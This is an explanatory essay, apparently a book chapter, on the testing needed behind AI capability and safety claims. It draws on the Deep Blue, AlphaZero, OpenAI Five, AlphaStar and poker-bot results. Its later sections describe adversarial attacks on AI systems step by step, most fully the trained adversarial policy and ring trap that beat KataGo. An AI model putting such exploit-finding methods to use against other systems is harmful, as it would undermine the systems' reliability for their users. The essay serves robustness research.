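A safety claim needs much more testing than a capability claim. To show that a system causes serious harm in fewer than one use in a million, a developer needs about three million uses without such harm. Those uses must resemble the ones the claim covers, and this estimate does not apply when an opponent is looking for a way to make the system fail.

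### Stopping while ahead

All these calculations assume that the number of games did not depend on the results. That was true within the New York match, since both sides had agreed to six games, but not across the series of matches, because IBM could decide after each one whether to play again.

Suppose two sides each have an even chance of winning any match, and one of them can keep asking for another. Its chance of losing three in a row is ½ × ½ × ½, or 1/8, so it has a 7/8 chance of winning at least one match out of three. If it stops at its first win and the public remembers only the last match, it will usually look like the stronger side.

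Counting every match weakens the trick but doesn't remove it. A side that loses twice and then wins is still behind by two matches to one. But an evenly matched side has a 5/8 chance of being ahead overall at some point during three matches, compared with a 7/8 chance of winning at least one.

Deep Blue's history partly resembles this. Schaeffer and Plaat count three meetings with Kasparov, beginning in 1989, when he easily beat its predecessor, Deep Thought, in two fast games. The machines lost the first two meetings, and IBM stopped after winning the third. But the designers spent the years between matches building better machines, and they had good reason to expect better results than they would have from repeating the same test until they won.

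### Adding the games of 1996

An obvious check on stopping while ahead is to count all the games. Kasparov leads 6½–5½ over the 12 games of 1996 and 1997. By the same method as before, the estimate is that he was 29 rating points stronger, with a range from about 125 points weaker to nearly 200 stronger. His lead is so small that the combined record doesn't show which player was stronger either.

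Pooling the 1996 and 1997 matches also treats two different machines as one. The IBM team's 2001 paper on Deep Blue describes "two distinct versions", one that lost to Kasparov and one that beat him. Between the matches, the team increased the number of chess chips from 216 to 480 and redesigned the chip. The new chip scored positions using over 8,000 features, up from about 6,400. The 1996 machine searched 50 to 100 million positions a second, while the 1997 machine averaged 126 million in its longer searches during the match.

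Deep Blue's designers added some of the new features in response to specific problems in the 1996 games, so Kasparov's wins that year are poor evidence of how he would have done against the machine a year later. The 1996 score also includes a game that Deep Blue played without its opening library because of a configuration error.

The scores alone would not prove that Deep Blue had improved. It gained 1½ points from one match to the next, and luck can easily produce a gain that size over six games. The main evidence for improvement is the engineering, with a little support from the test matches that a smaller version played against grandmasters. That version, Deep Blue Junior, scored 2½ out of 6 before the 1996 match and 3 out of 4 before the 1997 one.

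A sensible estimate would give the 1996 games some weight, though people could reasonably disagree about how much. Leaving them out rewards IBM for stopping after a win, while counting them fully judges the 1997 machine by an older one.

### Why the audience needs every result

Bayesian statisticians have a good reply to the worry about stopping. They take results to favour whichever hypothesis made them more likely, and they measure the strength of the evidence by the ratio of the results' probabilities under the two hypotheses. The reason for stopping does not affect this ratio, as long as everyone can see all the results.

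Suppose a program is either equal to the champion and wins half its matches, or stronger and wins three-quarters of them. It loses two matches and wins the third, and its developer then retires it. An equal program would produce that sequence with probability ½ × ½ × ½, or 1/8, and a stronger one with probability ¼ × ¼ × ¾, or 3/64. The sequence is therefore about 2.7 times as likely if the program is equal to the champion. These figures are the same whether the developer had planned three matches or stopped because the program had won. Anyone who counts all three matches will conclude that the program is probably not the stronger one.

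The reply no longer works if the developer can hide its defeats. A stronger program wins a single match with probability ¾ and an equal one with probability ½, so to an audience that hears only about the win and takes it for the only match, the result would seem to favour the stronger program by 1.5 to 1. But suppose the developer was prepared to play up to three matches in private and announce the first win. An equal program would win at least once with probability 7/8 and a stronger one with probability 63/64, so the announcement favours the stronger program by only about 1.1 to 1. With unlimited private attempts, either program would eventually win, and the announcement would be no evidence that the program was stronger.

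AlphaGo's early history shows how easily an audience can miss private attempts. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 at DeepMind's London office in October 2015, but the public didn't hear about it until January 2016. When AlphaGo later played online under the name Master, DeepMind did not publicly confirm its identity until it had won nearly all its 60 games. The game records were public, but if Master had lost heavily, DeepMind could have abandoned the account without ever claiming it. Nothing suggests that the company hid a defeat, and testing a system quietly before a public event is normal and prudent, but outsiders could not have known how many attempts there had been.

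Private testing can hide a weakness from the audience even when every public match is on the record. If a developer retires a system because its own staff found a weakness, the decision to stop is evidence about the system, but the audience cannot use it.

### When the developer decides how much evidence there is

The party that controls the testing has an advantage even when every result is public and the audience reasons perfectly. The economists Henry and Ottaviani showed this in *Research and the Approval Process* (2019), with drug trials as their main example.

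In their model, an informer, such as a drug company, tries to persuade an evaluator, such as a regulator. The informer pays for the research and profits from approval whether or not the drug is good. The evaluator gains by approving a good drug and loses by approving a bad one. Both start with the same estimate of the chance that the drug is good and see each result as it comes in.

At some level of confidence the evaluator is indifferent between approving the drug and rejecting it. If a wrong approval does as much harm as a right one does good, this threshold is 50 per cent. If it does nine times as much harm, the threshold is 90 per cent. If the informer can make a single take-it-or-leave-it request for approval, it will stop the research as soon as the evidence reaches the threshold, because any further result could only put the approval at risk. It will give up if the early results are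 bad enough.

For example, suppose a drug has a 30 per cent chance of being good, the evaluator approves at 50 per cent, and research is free and instant. The informer will win approval 60 per cent of the time. Every good drug gets through, but half the approved drugs are bad. Nobody has lied or hidden anything, and the evaluator's estimate is correct each time. Yet the evaluator gains nothing on average, because the informer stops as soon as approval is barely worthwhile.

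This fits with the Bayesian reply, because the stopping rule lets the informer choose how much evidence there will be without making that evidence misleading. Henry and Ottaviani add that the same holds even if the informer sees the results first in private, provided it can prove the ones it discloses and the evaluator can see how long the research lasted. If the evaluator can't see how long it lasted, the problem of hidden matches returns.

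Real evaluators may do worse than the ones in the model. *Persuasion Bias in Science* reports an experiment on a related game, in which researchers could use private information to choose a favourable sample. The researchers behaved as the theory predicted and always benefited from the chance to manipulate, but the evaluators' behaviour differed significantly from it.

The obvious remedy, letting the evaluator demand more research, makes the informer give up sooner on drugs that start badly, because it has to spend more to reach the higher standard. Some of those drugs are good. Henry and Ottaviani find that if research is expensive enough, society can be better off leaving the informer in charge. They also find that an evaluator does better to commit in advance to a somewhat lower standard than it would otherwise hold out for, because the informer then persists for longer.

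The model helps explain why a developer would stop after a persuasive win even if it had nothing to hide. It fits chess imperfectly, because a match differs from a drug application and the public can change its mind about a program, which the model does not allow. The model also suggests that critics should be careful about demanding rematches, since a company that expects endless demands may decide never to play in public. Fixing the number of games in advance solves part of the problem, but IBM and Kasparov did that and chose far too few.

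### AlphaZero against Stockfish

A match can be long enough to be statistically conclusive and still leave room for dispute about its conditions. In December 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that had learned chess from the rules alone by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reported a 100-game match against Stockfish, a free program that had won the leading computer chess championship in 2016. AlphaZero won 28 games, 25 of them with White, drew 72 and lost none.

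The match took place behind closed doors, according to *Google's AlphaZero Destroys Stockfish In 100-Game Match*, and one of Stockfish's original authors, Tord Romstad, objected to how DeepMind had set up his program. Doggers, in *AlphaZero Chess*, published his comments in full. Romstad called the results "not particularly meaningful" and made four complaints:

- Each side had exactly one minute per move. Stockfish's programmers had put a lot of work into teaching it when to spend extra time, and the fixed limit made that work useless.
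- The version of Stockfish was a year old.
- It ran with 64 search threads (parallel streams of calculation), far more than anyone had properly tested.
- It had too little hash memory, where a chess program stores positions it has already examined.

The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura added that AlphaZero had a supercomputer while Stockfish had something like his own laptop. This was unfair to DeepMind, because AlphaZero used thousands of Google's specialised chips only in training and played the match on a single machine with four. Romstad made the point better when he said that comparing the two programs was like comparing "apples to orangutans" because they ran on such different hardware.

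DeepMind played a longer match in early 2018 and published it that December. Silver, Hubert and colleagues gave Stockfish the same number of processor cores as in the championship and used a normal chess clock (*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*). Stockfish also had the larger memory and a database of solved endgames, according to Pete (2018) in *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match*.

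| | 2017 match | 2018 match |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| Thinking time | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per game, plus 15 seconds per move |
| Stockfish's processing | 64 threads | 44 cores |
| Stockfish's hash memory | 1 GB | 32 GB |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| AlphaZero's score | 64% | 57.45% |
| AlphaZero's implied Elo lead | 100 | 52 |
| Rough 95% range | 67 to 134 | 44 to 60 |

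AlphaZero won again, but its lead fell by about half. The two ranges do not overlap, so luck is unlikely to explain the drop. Stockfish's better settings may account for some of it. DeepMind had also updated AlphaZero, and longer thinking time usually produces more draws, which shrink Elo differences. Romstad had predicted many more draws under normal conditions, and the share of draws rose from 72 to 84 per cent. He was right that the conditions had affected the score, but AlphaZero was still the stronger program, as DeepMind had claimed.

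The 2018 lead of 52 points is slightly smaller than the 58 points that Deep Blue's win over Kasparov implies, but it is much less uncertain. Its range is 16 points wide after 1,000 games, compared with about 450 points after Deep Blue's six.

DeepMind also varied the conditions, which answered the critics better than more games under one set of rules could have. AlphaZero beat a January 2018 version of Stockfish and one that used a strong library of prepared openings. It still won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. According to chess24, Stockfish came out ahead only when AlphaZero had a thirtieth as much time.

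These extra matches show that a failure rate measured under one set of conditions may not hold under another. AlphaZero lost none of its 100 games in 2017, which by the rule of three put its loss rate below about 3 per cent. Its six losses in 1,000 games in the main match of 2018 were consistent with that limit. But Pete reports that when Stockfish had its opening library, it won a substantial number of the games in which AlphaZero played Black. This was partly because DeepMind had made AlphaZero choose its opening moves slightly at random, to avoid repeating games.

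Some of the original complaints still applied. DeepMind still ran both programs itself. It first released 20 games chosen by a grandmaster, and later 210, so outsiders could not check the published totals game by game. The newest Stockfish it had tested was almost a year old when the paper came out. Anyone could download Stockfish and try it with different settings, but only DeepMind could run AlphaZero. Volunteers set out to reproduce AlphaZero's methods in an open-source program, Lc0, and entered it in public tournaments against Stockfish. Those games tested DeepMind's methods under conditions outsiders could inspect, but they did not test AlphaZero itself.

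## When the public was let in briefly: Dota 2 and StarCraft

DeepMind ran both sides of AlphaZero's matches against Stockfish, but OpenAI let the public play against its system for the video game Dota 2. The system was open to anyone with an internet connection for a long weekend in April 2019, five days after it beat the world champions. DeepMind also put its StarCraft II program on a public server that year, but the program played anonymously.

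### The two games

In Dota 2, two teams of five compete to destroy the main building in each other's base. Each player controls one character, called a hero. Weak computer-controlled soldiers, called creeps, march from each base towards the other throughout the game. Players earn gold by killing creeps and enemy heroes, and spend it on items that strengthen their heroes. They can see only the parts of the map near their team's units and buildings. A game usually lasts about 45 minutes. The teams choose their heroes beforehand, and a bad choice can nearly decide the result.

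StarCraft II is usually played one-on-one. Each player picks one of three races, gathers resources, builds a base and an army, and sends out scouts to see what the opponent is doing. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) likens the game to rock-paper-scissors because it has no single best strategy. A long run of wins is therefore weaker evidence of how a player will do against the next opponent than it would be in chess, since that opponent may try something none of the others did.

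### The one-on-one bot of 2017

OpenAI began with a small one-on-one version of Dota 2, which a player wins by killing the opponent's hero twice or destroying a tower. On 11 August 2017 its bot beat Danil "Dendi" Ishutin, a former world champion, 2–0 on the main stage of The International, the game's annual championship. OpenAI's announcement, *Dota 2* (2017), described the bot as undefeated that week against many top professionals.

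Five days later, OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) gave a fuller account. On the Monday before the show, a professional called Pajkatt won one game out of three by buying an item called a magic wand unusually early. The bot had never trained against this, and it took on a fight it could not win. OpenAI added the purchase to the bot's training. On Thursday Sumail, whom OpenAI called the top one-on-one player in the world, lost six games to the newest version and said it was unbeatable, but he beat the previous day's version two games to one. Dendi played an even newer version, which won 60 per cent of its games against Thursday's.

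So "undefeated" was true only of the latest version on each day, and the longest series any of these professionals played was ten games. OpenAI was improving its bot quickly and had no reason to freeze it for them, but a player who found a weakness might not be able to use it a few days later.

OpenAI also set the bot up elsewhere at The International and invited people to beat it by any means they liked. They played more than 1,000 games and found three kinds of tactic that worked:

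- A player could get the creeps to chase him just as they appeared, and keep doing it until he had dozens of them trailing him around the map. Eventually the bot's tower fell.
- A player could buy two items that made him faster than the bot at the start, use the speed to get an early kill, and then needed only one more.
- A very good player could kill the bot in the opening moments by landing three to five spells in quick succession.

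The third is ordinary skill. The first is much stranger, and a human opponent would presumably notice the crowd of creeps and respond. Other odd ideas failed, including an attempt to distract the bot with a courier, the unit that carries items to a hero. The post does not give how many games people won, so it shows that the weaknesses existed but not how reliably players could exploit them.

OpenAI concluded that situations very different from its training could still confuse the bot. It thought it could patch these particular faults, as it had patched the one Pajkatt had exposed, but for the full game it wanted a system that could cope with "totally weird and wacky situations" it had never seen.

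### OpenAI Five against the professionals

That system was OpenAI Five, in which five copies of one neural network each controlled a hero. It learned by playing against itself. On 5 August 2018 it met five strong players, four of them with professional experience, in front of an audience. OpenAI (2018) reported that the system chose its own heroes for the first two games, estimated its chances of winning at 95 and 76 per cent, and won both easily. For the third game OpenAI let the audience choose the system's heroes, and the audience deliberately chose badly. The system estimated its chances at 2.9 per cent before the game began, and it lost after about 36 minutes.

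OpenAI had invited this defeat, and a human team with the same heroes might have lost too, so it is hard to say how much the loss reveals. It does show that the first two results depended partly on who chose the heroes.

Later that month Five lost both its games at The International, one to the professional team paiN Gaming and one to a team of Chinese stars. A third party had chosen the line-ups. OpenAI had also dropped a rule that gave each hero its own invulnerable courier, and Five had trained for only six days without that rule. In *The International 2018* (2018), OpenAI said that it did not think the courier change was to blame and that Five needed more training and fewer bugs.

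*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019), the team's technical paper, lists a private match that OpenAI's post on The International did not mention. Two weeks before the tournament, Five lost 2–1 to the professional Team Secret. Counting that match, Five won one of its first five games against professional teams. It then won ten games in a row in private against three other teams between October 2018 and February 2019. Three of those wins came with the line-ups set for The International, so Five had overcome the trouble it had there.

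On 13 April 2019 Five played OG, the reigning champions, in San Francisco and won 2–0. Two games alone would be weak evidence, but with the ten private wins they make 12 in a row, which at 95 per cent confidence puts Five's win rate against such teams above about 78 per cent. Starting the count just after the last defeat biases this estimate in Five's favour, but there was a real change at that point. OpenAI (2019) attributed the improvement to eight times as much training.

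Five had beaten the champions at a restricted version of the game. It could play only 17 of the 117 heroes, and OpenAI had removed some items that let a player control several units at once. Five followed simple hand-written rules to buy items. It saw only what its own side could see, but it saw all of it at once, while a human has to move the view around. The Register's *OpenAI retires its Dota-2 playing bots after crushing e-sport pros* was therefore not quite right in reporting that Five could see the whole map.

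The limit on heroes was the most serious of these. There are 6,188 ways to choose five heroes from 17 and about 167.5 million to choose five from 117, so the full game has some 27,000 times as many possible teams. OpenAI tried training with up to 25 heroes. The system's play with the new ones reached about the level of the top 5 per cent of players but wasn't improving fast enough to be ready to play OG. The team suspected that skills learned with some heroes would carry over to the rest, and quick trials with up to 80 heroes supported this, but it never trained a professional-level system with more heroes to find out.

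### The Arena

OpenAI retired Five from competition two days after the win but announced one last test. Berner and colleagues wrote that beating the champions in a single showmatch did not prove Five could handle everything the wider community might try. OpenAI wanted to know whether people could find a way to beat it consistently, so from 18 to 21 April 2019 it let anyone play against Five, or with it as a teammate, in an event called the Arena.

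This was a proper retest, and close to independent testing. OpenAI still chose the dates and the 17 heroes, but not the opponents or their tactics, and players could stream their games and discuss what they found. According to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*, OpenAI had switched off the bots' learning, so everyone played against the same version and a tactic that worked on Friday would still work on Sunday.

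Human teams, 3,193 in all, played 7,257 competitive games and won 42. OpenAI reported a win rate of 99.4 per cent for its bots, which includes as wins the 3,140 games that humans abandoned.

| Abandoned games | Games counted | Bots' wins | Bots' win rate | Human wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as bots' wins | 7,257 | 7,215 | 99.4% | 1 in 173 |
| Left out | 4,117 | 4,075 | 99.0% | 1 in 98 |

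Berner and colleagues defended counting abandoned games as wins on the grounds that people often quit when they were losing, sometimes as soon as they saw the two sides' heroes, whereas Five never quit. They acknowledged that a few people had probably left for technical or personal reasons. Their defence is reasonable, and since the bots would probably have won most of the abandoned games, the true win rate is likely to lie between the two counts. Leaving those games out hardly changes the win rate, but it nearly doubles the rate at which the bots lost, which the Arena was meant to measure. Some reports mixed the two counts. GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* gave 4,075 wins and 99.4 per cent in the same sentence.

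Neither average shows the large differences between opponents. Only 29 teams, fewer than one in 100, won a game. The first was Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, after the bots had won more than 450 games over six hours. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reported that one team took ten of the 42 human wins and that three others won three games in a row.

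ONE Esports reported that the ten wins were consecutive and described the team's tactics. The players avoided fights with the bots and spread out to attack along different paths. They killed the bots' creeps before these could reach the base, because buildings in Dota 2 are much harder to damage when the attackers have no creeps nearby. They used invisibility, which the bots handled badly, to slip in, hit buildings and escape. After exposing the main building, they destroyed it quickly with items bought for the purpose, and the bots were slow to defend it.

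Luck can't explain ten straight wins, which would almost never happen if every team had a 1-in-98 chance in each game. A team needs about a 74 per cent chance of winning each game to have even a 1-in-20 chance of winning ten in a row. OpenAI wanted to know whether anyone could beat Five consistently, and at least one team apparently could.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, drew a more favourable conclusion. He told GamesBeat that players had catalogued every weakness but that nobody had found the "easy-to-execute exploits" that hand-programmed bots suffer from. This seems fair. Nobody reported a trick as simple as the one with the creeps in 2017, although people played about seven times as many games, and most of the players who beat Five held the game's highest rank. Brockman also said the result gave OpenAI more confidence that it could make future AI systems robust and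 hard to subvert, but that is a lot to infer from a weekend of play in a single game.

### Too little time to learn

The Arena was open for 78 hours. The average team played just over two games, enough to try one new idea after a loss. But players shared what they learned on Reddit and Discord, so teams did not have to start from nothing. WIN.gg reported that only three teams had won in the first 1,000 games. Another 26 teams won in the remaining 6,257, a slightly higher rate, but the numbers are too small to show that players were learning to beat the AI.

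OG's Johan Sundstein, who plays as N0tail, had said in an interview after losing to Five that his team would surely win at least one game out of five, and that after 50 games it would win very reliably. Playing more games favored the human players, even if professionals often say such things after a defeat, because people could learn between games and Five, with its learning switched off, could not.

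While the Arena was still running, members of the OpenAI team explained why they were closing it, answering questions in a Reddit thread that one of them, nadipity, had opened. They said the main difficulty was that Valve, the game's publisher, regularly changes Dota 2, and Five needed more training after every change. They also thought there was little more to gain from competition and wanted to use the game for research.

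The cost of retraining was a good reason not to keep Five open to the public indefinitely, but a weaker reason to stop after one weekend, because Five could have kept playing until the next update. Running it took fairly little computing power, about 16 processor cores per game. When someone suggested keeping an old version of Dota 2 for people to play Five on, nadipity replied that this was possible but would take some maintenance, and that switching between versions would be difficult for the wider public. A few dozen determined teams could probably have managed the switching.

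OpenAI later trained a second system, Rerun, from scratch in two months. It won more than 98 per cent of its games against the final version of Five. This shows that OpenAI's methods could produce a stronger player. But Rerun, like Five, learned by playing against itself, so its results against Five don't show whether the ten-win team's tactics would have beaten it too. Berner and colleagues' list of matches against leading human players ends with the match against OG.

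### AlphaStar on stage and in disguise

DeepMind's StarCraft II program, AlphaStar, became famous through matches that the public did not see live. In December 2018 it beat two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, by 5–0 each. DeepMind announced the results in a livestream on 24 January 2019. Every AlphaStar win shown on the stream was a recording, as Rock Paper Shotgun's *Google DeepMind AI beats StarCraft 2 pros 10-1* pointed out.

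The ten games took place on one map with one race, the Protoss. TLO was a very good Protoss player but normally competed with another race. The two men could use any tactics, but they had little chance to learn from one game to the next. AlphaStar was a group of separately trained networks, or agents, and DeepMind used a different one for each game, so a player who spotted a weakness in the first game had no reason to expect it in the second.

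AlphaStar also received a list of everything its side could see anywhere on the map, whereas a human has to move a camera to see different areas. Oriol Vinyals, who worked on the project, said on Reddit that DeepMind had relaxed the camera requirement mostly to save computation. DeepMind then trained a version that had to move the camera, and MaNa played it live during the stream. He scouted carefully, built an army to counter the one he found, and won.

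The camera may not have made the difference, since other things had also changed and one game is very little evidence. The new version was a prototype that had trained for seven days, half as long as the original group, and MaNa had had five weeks to think about his defeats.

DeepMind argued that AlphaStar had won in December through better decisions rather than its view of the map or its speed. It pointed out that the camera version was almost as strong on its internal ratings and that AlphaStar took fewer actions per minute than either human player. But those ratings came from games between agents, so they could not measure how much the wider view had helped against people. A few days later, DeepMind clarified that AlphaStar's bursts of useful actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

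For its next test, DeepMind made AlphaStar view the game through a camera, limited it to 22 actions in any five seconds, and had a professional approve the conditions. The new version could play all three races, and DeepMind entered it on Battle.net, the game's official server, under anonymous accounts. In October, a second announcement, also called DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), reported that the system had reached Grandmaster, the top league, with each race and ranked above 99.8 per cent of active players. This claim was more modest than January's, because the remaining 0.2 per cent included the best professionals, but the test was much fairer.

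Anonymity made the ladder games a good measure of ordinary strength, because people played as they would against anyone else. It also made the games a poor way to find weaknesses, because nobody could set out to confuse a machine. MaNa, who knew he was watching the program, said that as a professional he could still spot some. DeepMind had used special agents during training to expose the main agents' flaws, but this was an internal check.

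AlphaStar Final was DeepMind's name for the version that reached Grandmaster. DeepMind published a paper and the replays of the ladder games, but its October announcement offered no way to play against the program.

### What the opponents were allowed to do

The tests differed in ways that the headline scores conceal:

| Test | Games | Freedom to choose tactics | Chance to learn | What the developer published |
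|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 Dota bot, invited professionals | 2 to 10 each | Any, under tournament rules | Little, as the bot kept changing | Scores, including defeats |
| 2017 Dota bot, public at The International | Over 1,000 | Any | Repeated tries during the event | Winning tactics, but no count of wins |
| OpenAI Five v OG | 2 | Any, with 17 heroes | One game | Both results |
| Arena | 7,257 | Any, with 17 heroes | 78 hours against a fixed version | Number of defeats |
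| AlphaStar v TLO and MaNa | 5 each | Any, on one map | Little, as the agent changed every game | All replays |
| AlphaStar v MaNa, live | 1 | Any | Five weeks since his earlier games | Replay of the defeat |
| AlphaStar on Battle.net | Many | Any, but opponents did not know what they faced | Almost none | All replays |

Both companies published defeats, which audiences can't usually count on. OpenAI's 2017 post described the winning tactics but not how often they worked. Its paper on Five reported how often the system lost but not how, and readers had to learn from the press how the most successful team had won. An outsider needs both, because 42 unrelated defeats would be much less worrying than one method that works every time. DeepMind's replays let outsiders work out both, though doing so took patience.

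The total number of games is also a poor guide to how hard anyone searched for faults. Three thousand teams playing twice each will find the obvious ones, but a single team may need dozens of games against the same version to find a subtle one. The Arena produced plenty of brief attempts but very little of this sustained testing.

The ten-win team's method may have required teamwork that few others could match. But if ordinary players could have copied it, Five's win rate might have dropped sharply within weeks. Perhaps a few dozen more games would have settled the question, but OpenAI switched Five off on 22 April, the day after the Arena closed.

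## Failures that ordinary opponents do not find

One team beat OpenAI Five ten times in a row in the Arena, using a method that more than 3,000 other teams did not find. A win rate against all comers is weak evidence of whether such a method exists. Researchers who study games measure this separately as *exploitability*, which is how much a system loses to the opponent best suited to beat it.

Under the scoring used for Elo ratings, two perfect players who took turns to start would each average ½ per game. So:

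exploitability = (highest average score any opponent can get against the player) − ½

Exploitability ranges from 0, for a player whom nobody can beat on average, to ½, for a player who loses every game to some opponent.

Suppose 11 people hold a rock-paper-scissors tournament and each plays everyone else once. One always plays rock, one always plays paper, and the other nine always play scissors. The rock player wins nine games out of ten and comes first, about 380 Elo points above an average opponent. The paper player comes last, and their only win is against the rock player. But the rock player would lose to paper every time, and so has the worst possible exploitability. Someone who chose at random each time would average half a point per game against everybody, which is a mediocre record, but would have an exploitability of 0.

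Elo ratings give each player a single number, so they cannot represent a cycle in which paper beats rock, rock beats scissors and scissors beat paper.

Nobody can calculate exploitability exactly in a game as large as Go or no-limit poker, so testers can only look for an opponent that beats the program. Any such opponent sets a minimum for the program's exploitability, but if testers find none, their search may have missed one.

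### Poker programs that would lose less by folding

The best poker programs of the 2010s tried to approximate a strategy that no opponent could beat on average. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, measured how close these programs came in two-player poker where players can bet any amount they have. They tested four programs built for an annual competition, including the second- and third-place finishers from 2016.

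The simple attacker began by treating every hand the program might hold as equally likely. Each time the program acted, the attacker checked how often the program would have done the same with each possible hand, and revised the odds. It then chose the action that would win the most on average if nobody bet again.

Every program lost more than 3.18 big blinds a hand to this attacker. (A big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open each hand.) A player who folded every hand immediately would lose only 0.75. The top three programs in the 2016 competition were separated by less than 0.024 big blinds a hand in their matches with one another, and those matches did not reveal a weakness more than a hundred times as large. All three had the same basic design, and none was built to exploit the others.

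The attacker could look up what the program would do with every hand, which no opponent at a real table can do. The losses therefore measure how bad the flaw was, not how much a human opponent would have won.

The experiment showed that a better player can be easier to exploit and that an attack can fail against a weak system, and both findings matter for other kinds of testing. Slumbot finished second in the competition and beat third-placed Act1, but Act1 proved harder to exploit. Another program used only a few bet sizes. When the attacker kept to the same sizes, it lost 0.54 big blinds a hand, although a full calculation showed that the best opponent using those sizes would have won 0.09. Once the attacker could use other bet sizes, it won 2.4 big blinds a hand.

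### Outsiders rebuild DeepMind's methods

When DeepMind retired AlphaGo in 2017, outsiders had papers and game records but no program to attack. *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* (2019) describes how efforts to copy the original AlphaGo failed, mainly because the program had learned from a huge collection of expert games that others could not easily get. AlphaGo Zero needed no human games, so after DeepMind described it, anyone with enough computing power could try to build something similar.

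Volunteers donated time on their own graphics processors to train Leela Zero. Facebook trained ELF OpenGo on 2,000 graphics processors, and Tian, Ma and colleagues reported in *ELF OpenGo* (2019) that the program reached superhuman strength after nine days. They released the code, the trained networks and 20 million practice games. David Wu's *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) describes a third program, KataGo, which beat ELF OpenGo and learned about 50 times as efficiently.

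An early version of ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 players. With 95 per cent confidence, its win rate against such opponents was above 86 per cent. Tian and colleagues still found faults in it. In some games its estimated chance of winning suddenly dropped, partly because it had misread *ladders*, zigzag chases across the board that human players find fairly simple. The professionals gained an advantage from these mistakes but could not keep it.

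Outsiders could copy these programs, stop them from learning and play against them for as long as they liked.

### Training a player to beat KataGo

An *adversarial policy* is a player that learns only to beat one particular system, and may play badly against everyone else. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained one against KataGo. They chose KataGo because it was the strongest Go program available to the public and they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. They went about it as follows:

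1. They froze a copy of KataGo, so that it could not learn from its defeats.
2. They started the attacker from random settings and had it play the frozen copy over and over. It learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to beat KataGo and not to imitate it.
3. When the attacker looked ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could put any position to this network but gave the attacker no access to its internal settings.
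4. A beginner would lose every game to KataGo and learn little, so they began with old, weak versions of the program. Each time the attacker was winning often enough, they moved it on to a stronger version or let KataGo search further ahead.

The fourth step was possible because KataGo's developers publish its whole training history, including the early versions.

The first attacker won by tricking KataGo into passing too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and KataGo passed while it was behind under the scoring rules it had been trained on. The attacker won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo's search was switched off. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until doing so could not change the result. The first attacker lost all 1,000 games against this patched version, so the researchers trained a second attacker.

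The second attacker took about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it found a much deeper fault. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The attacker got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then surrounded the ring. KataGo's network badly misjudged whether such a ring was in danger. For most of the game it typically estimated its chances of winning at above 99 per cent, and that estimate often fell sharply only one move before the capture.

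The attacker won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo without the patch, when KataGo searched 4,096 positions before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than any human at this setting. By the formula, KataGo's exploitability was at least 0.47 out of a possible 0.5. KataGo did better when it searched 10 million positions a move, which takes over an hour on good home hardware, but it still lost 72 per cent of 50 games. With so few games, the true rate could be as low as about 60 per cent.

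The attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, but ordinary club players easily beat the attacker. The results form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, so ranking Go players by their results would not have identified the attacker as a threat to the best program in the world.

Other Go programs shared KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the same attacker won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but the attacker was still choosing its moves by predicting KataGo's replies, and a player of its ordinary strength should hardly ever beat either program.

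People could use the trap far more successfully. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, studied the attacker's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90 per cent of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He won even after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would almost certainly beat anyone. Other players used the same trap to beat ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt.

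Go enthusiasts and professionals had been using KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited the fault before they did. Most users wanted to improve their Go or analyse their games, and someone playing good Go has no reason to steer towards a giant ring. Finding the fault took an opponent that was not trying to play good Go and had enough computing power to keep trying. OpenAI's Arena may have closed too soon for players to find the deeper faults in Five, but KataGo's history suggests that more time alone is not always enough.

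### Patches and new attacks

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08 per cent, from positions in which the trap was already under way. The old attacker won none of its 50 games against the May 2023 network, even when KataGo searched only 32 positions a move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved networks. Using a slightly different version of the trap, it won 47 per cent of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions a move.

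*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, tested this defence and two others, each against attackers trained to get round it.

| Program attacked | Defence | Positions searched per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Practice from trap positions | 4,096 | 47% |
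| KataGo, December 2023 | More of the same practice | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | More of the same practice | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Added positions from newer attacks | 65,536 | 56% |
| Retrained KataGo | Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program | Different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

The win rates show that practising against known attacks did not protect KataGo from new ones, but the attackers had different amounts of training, so the rates do not show that KataGo got worse between May 2023 and May 2024. The 27 per cent figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, the team's own summary of the work.

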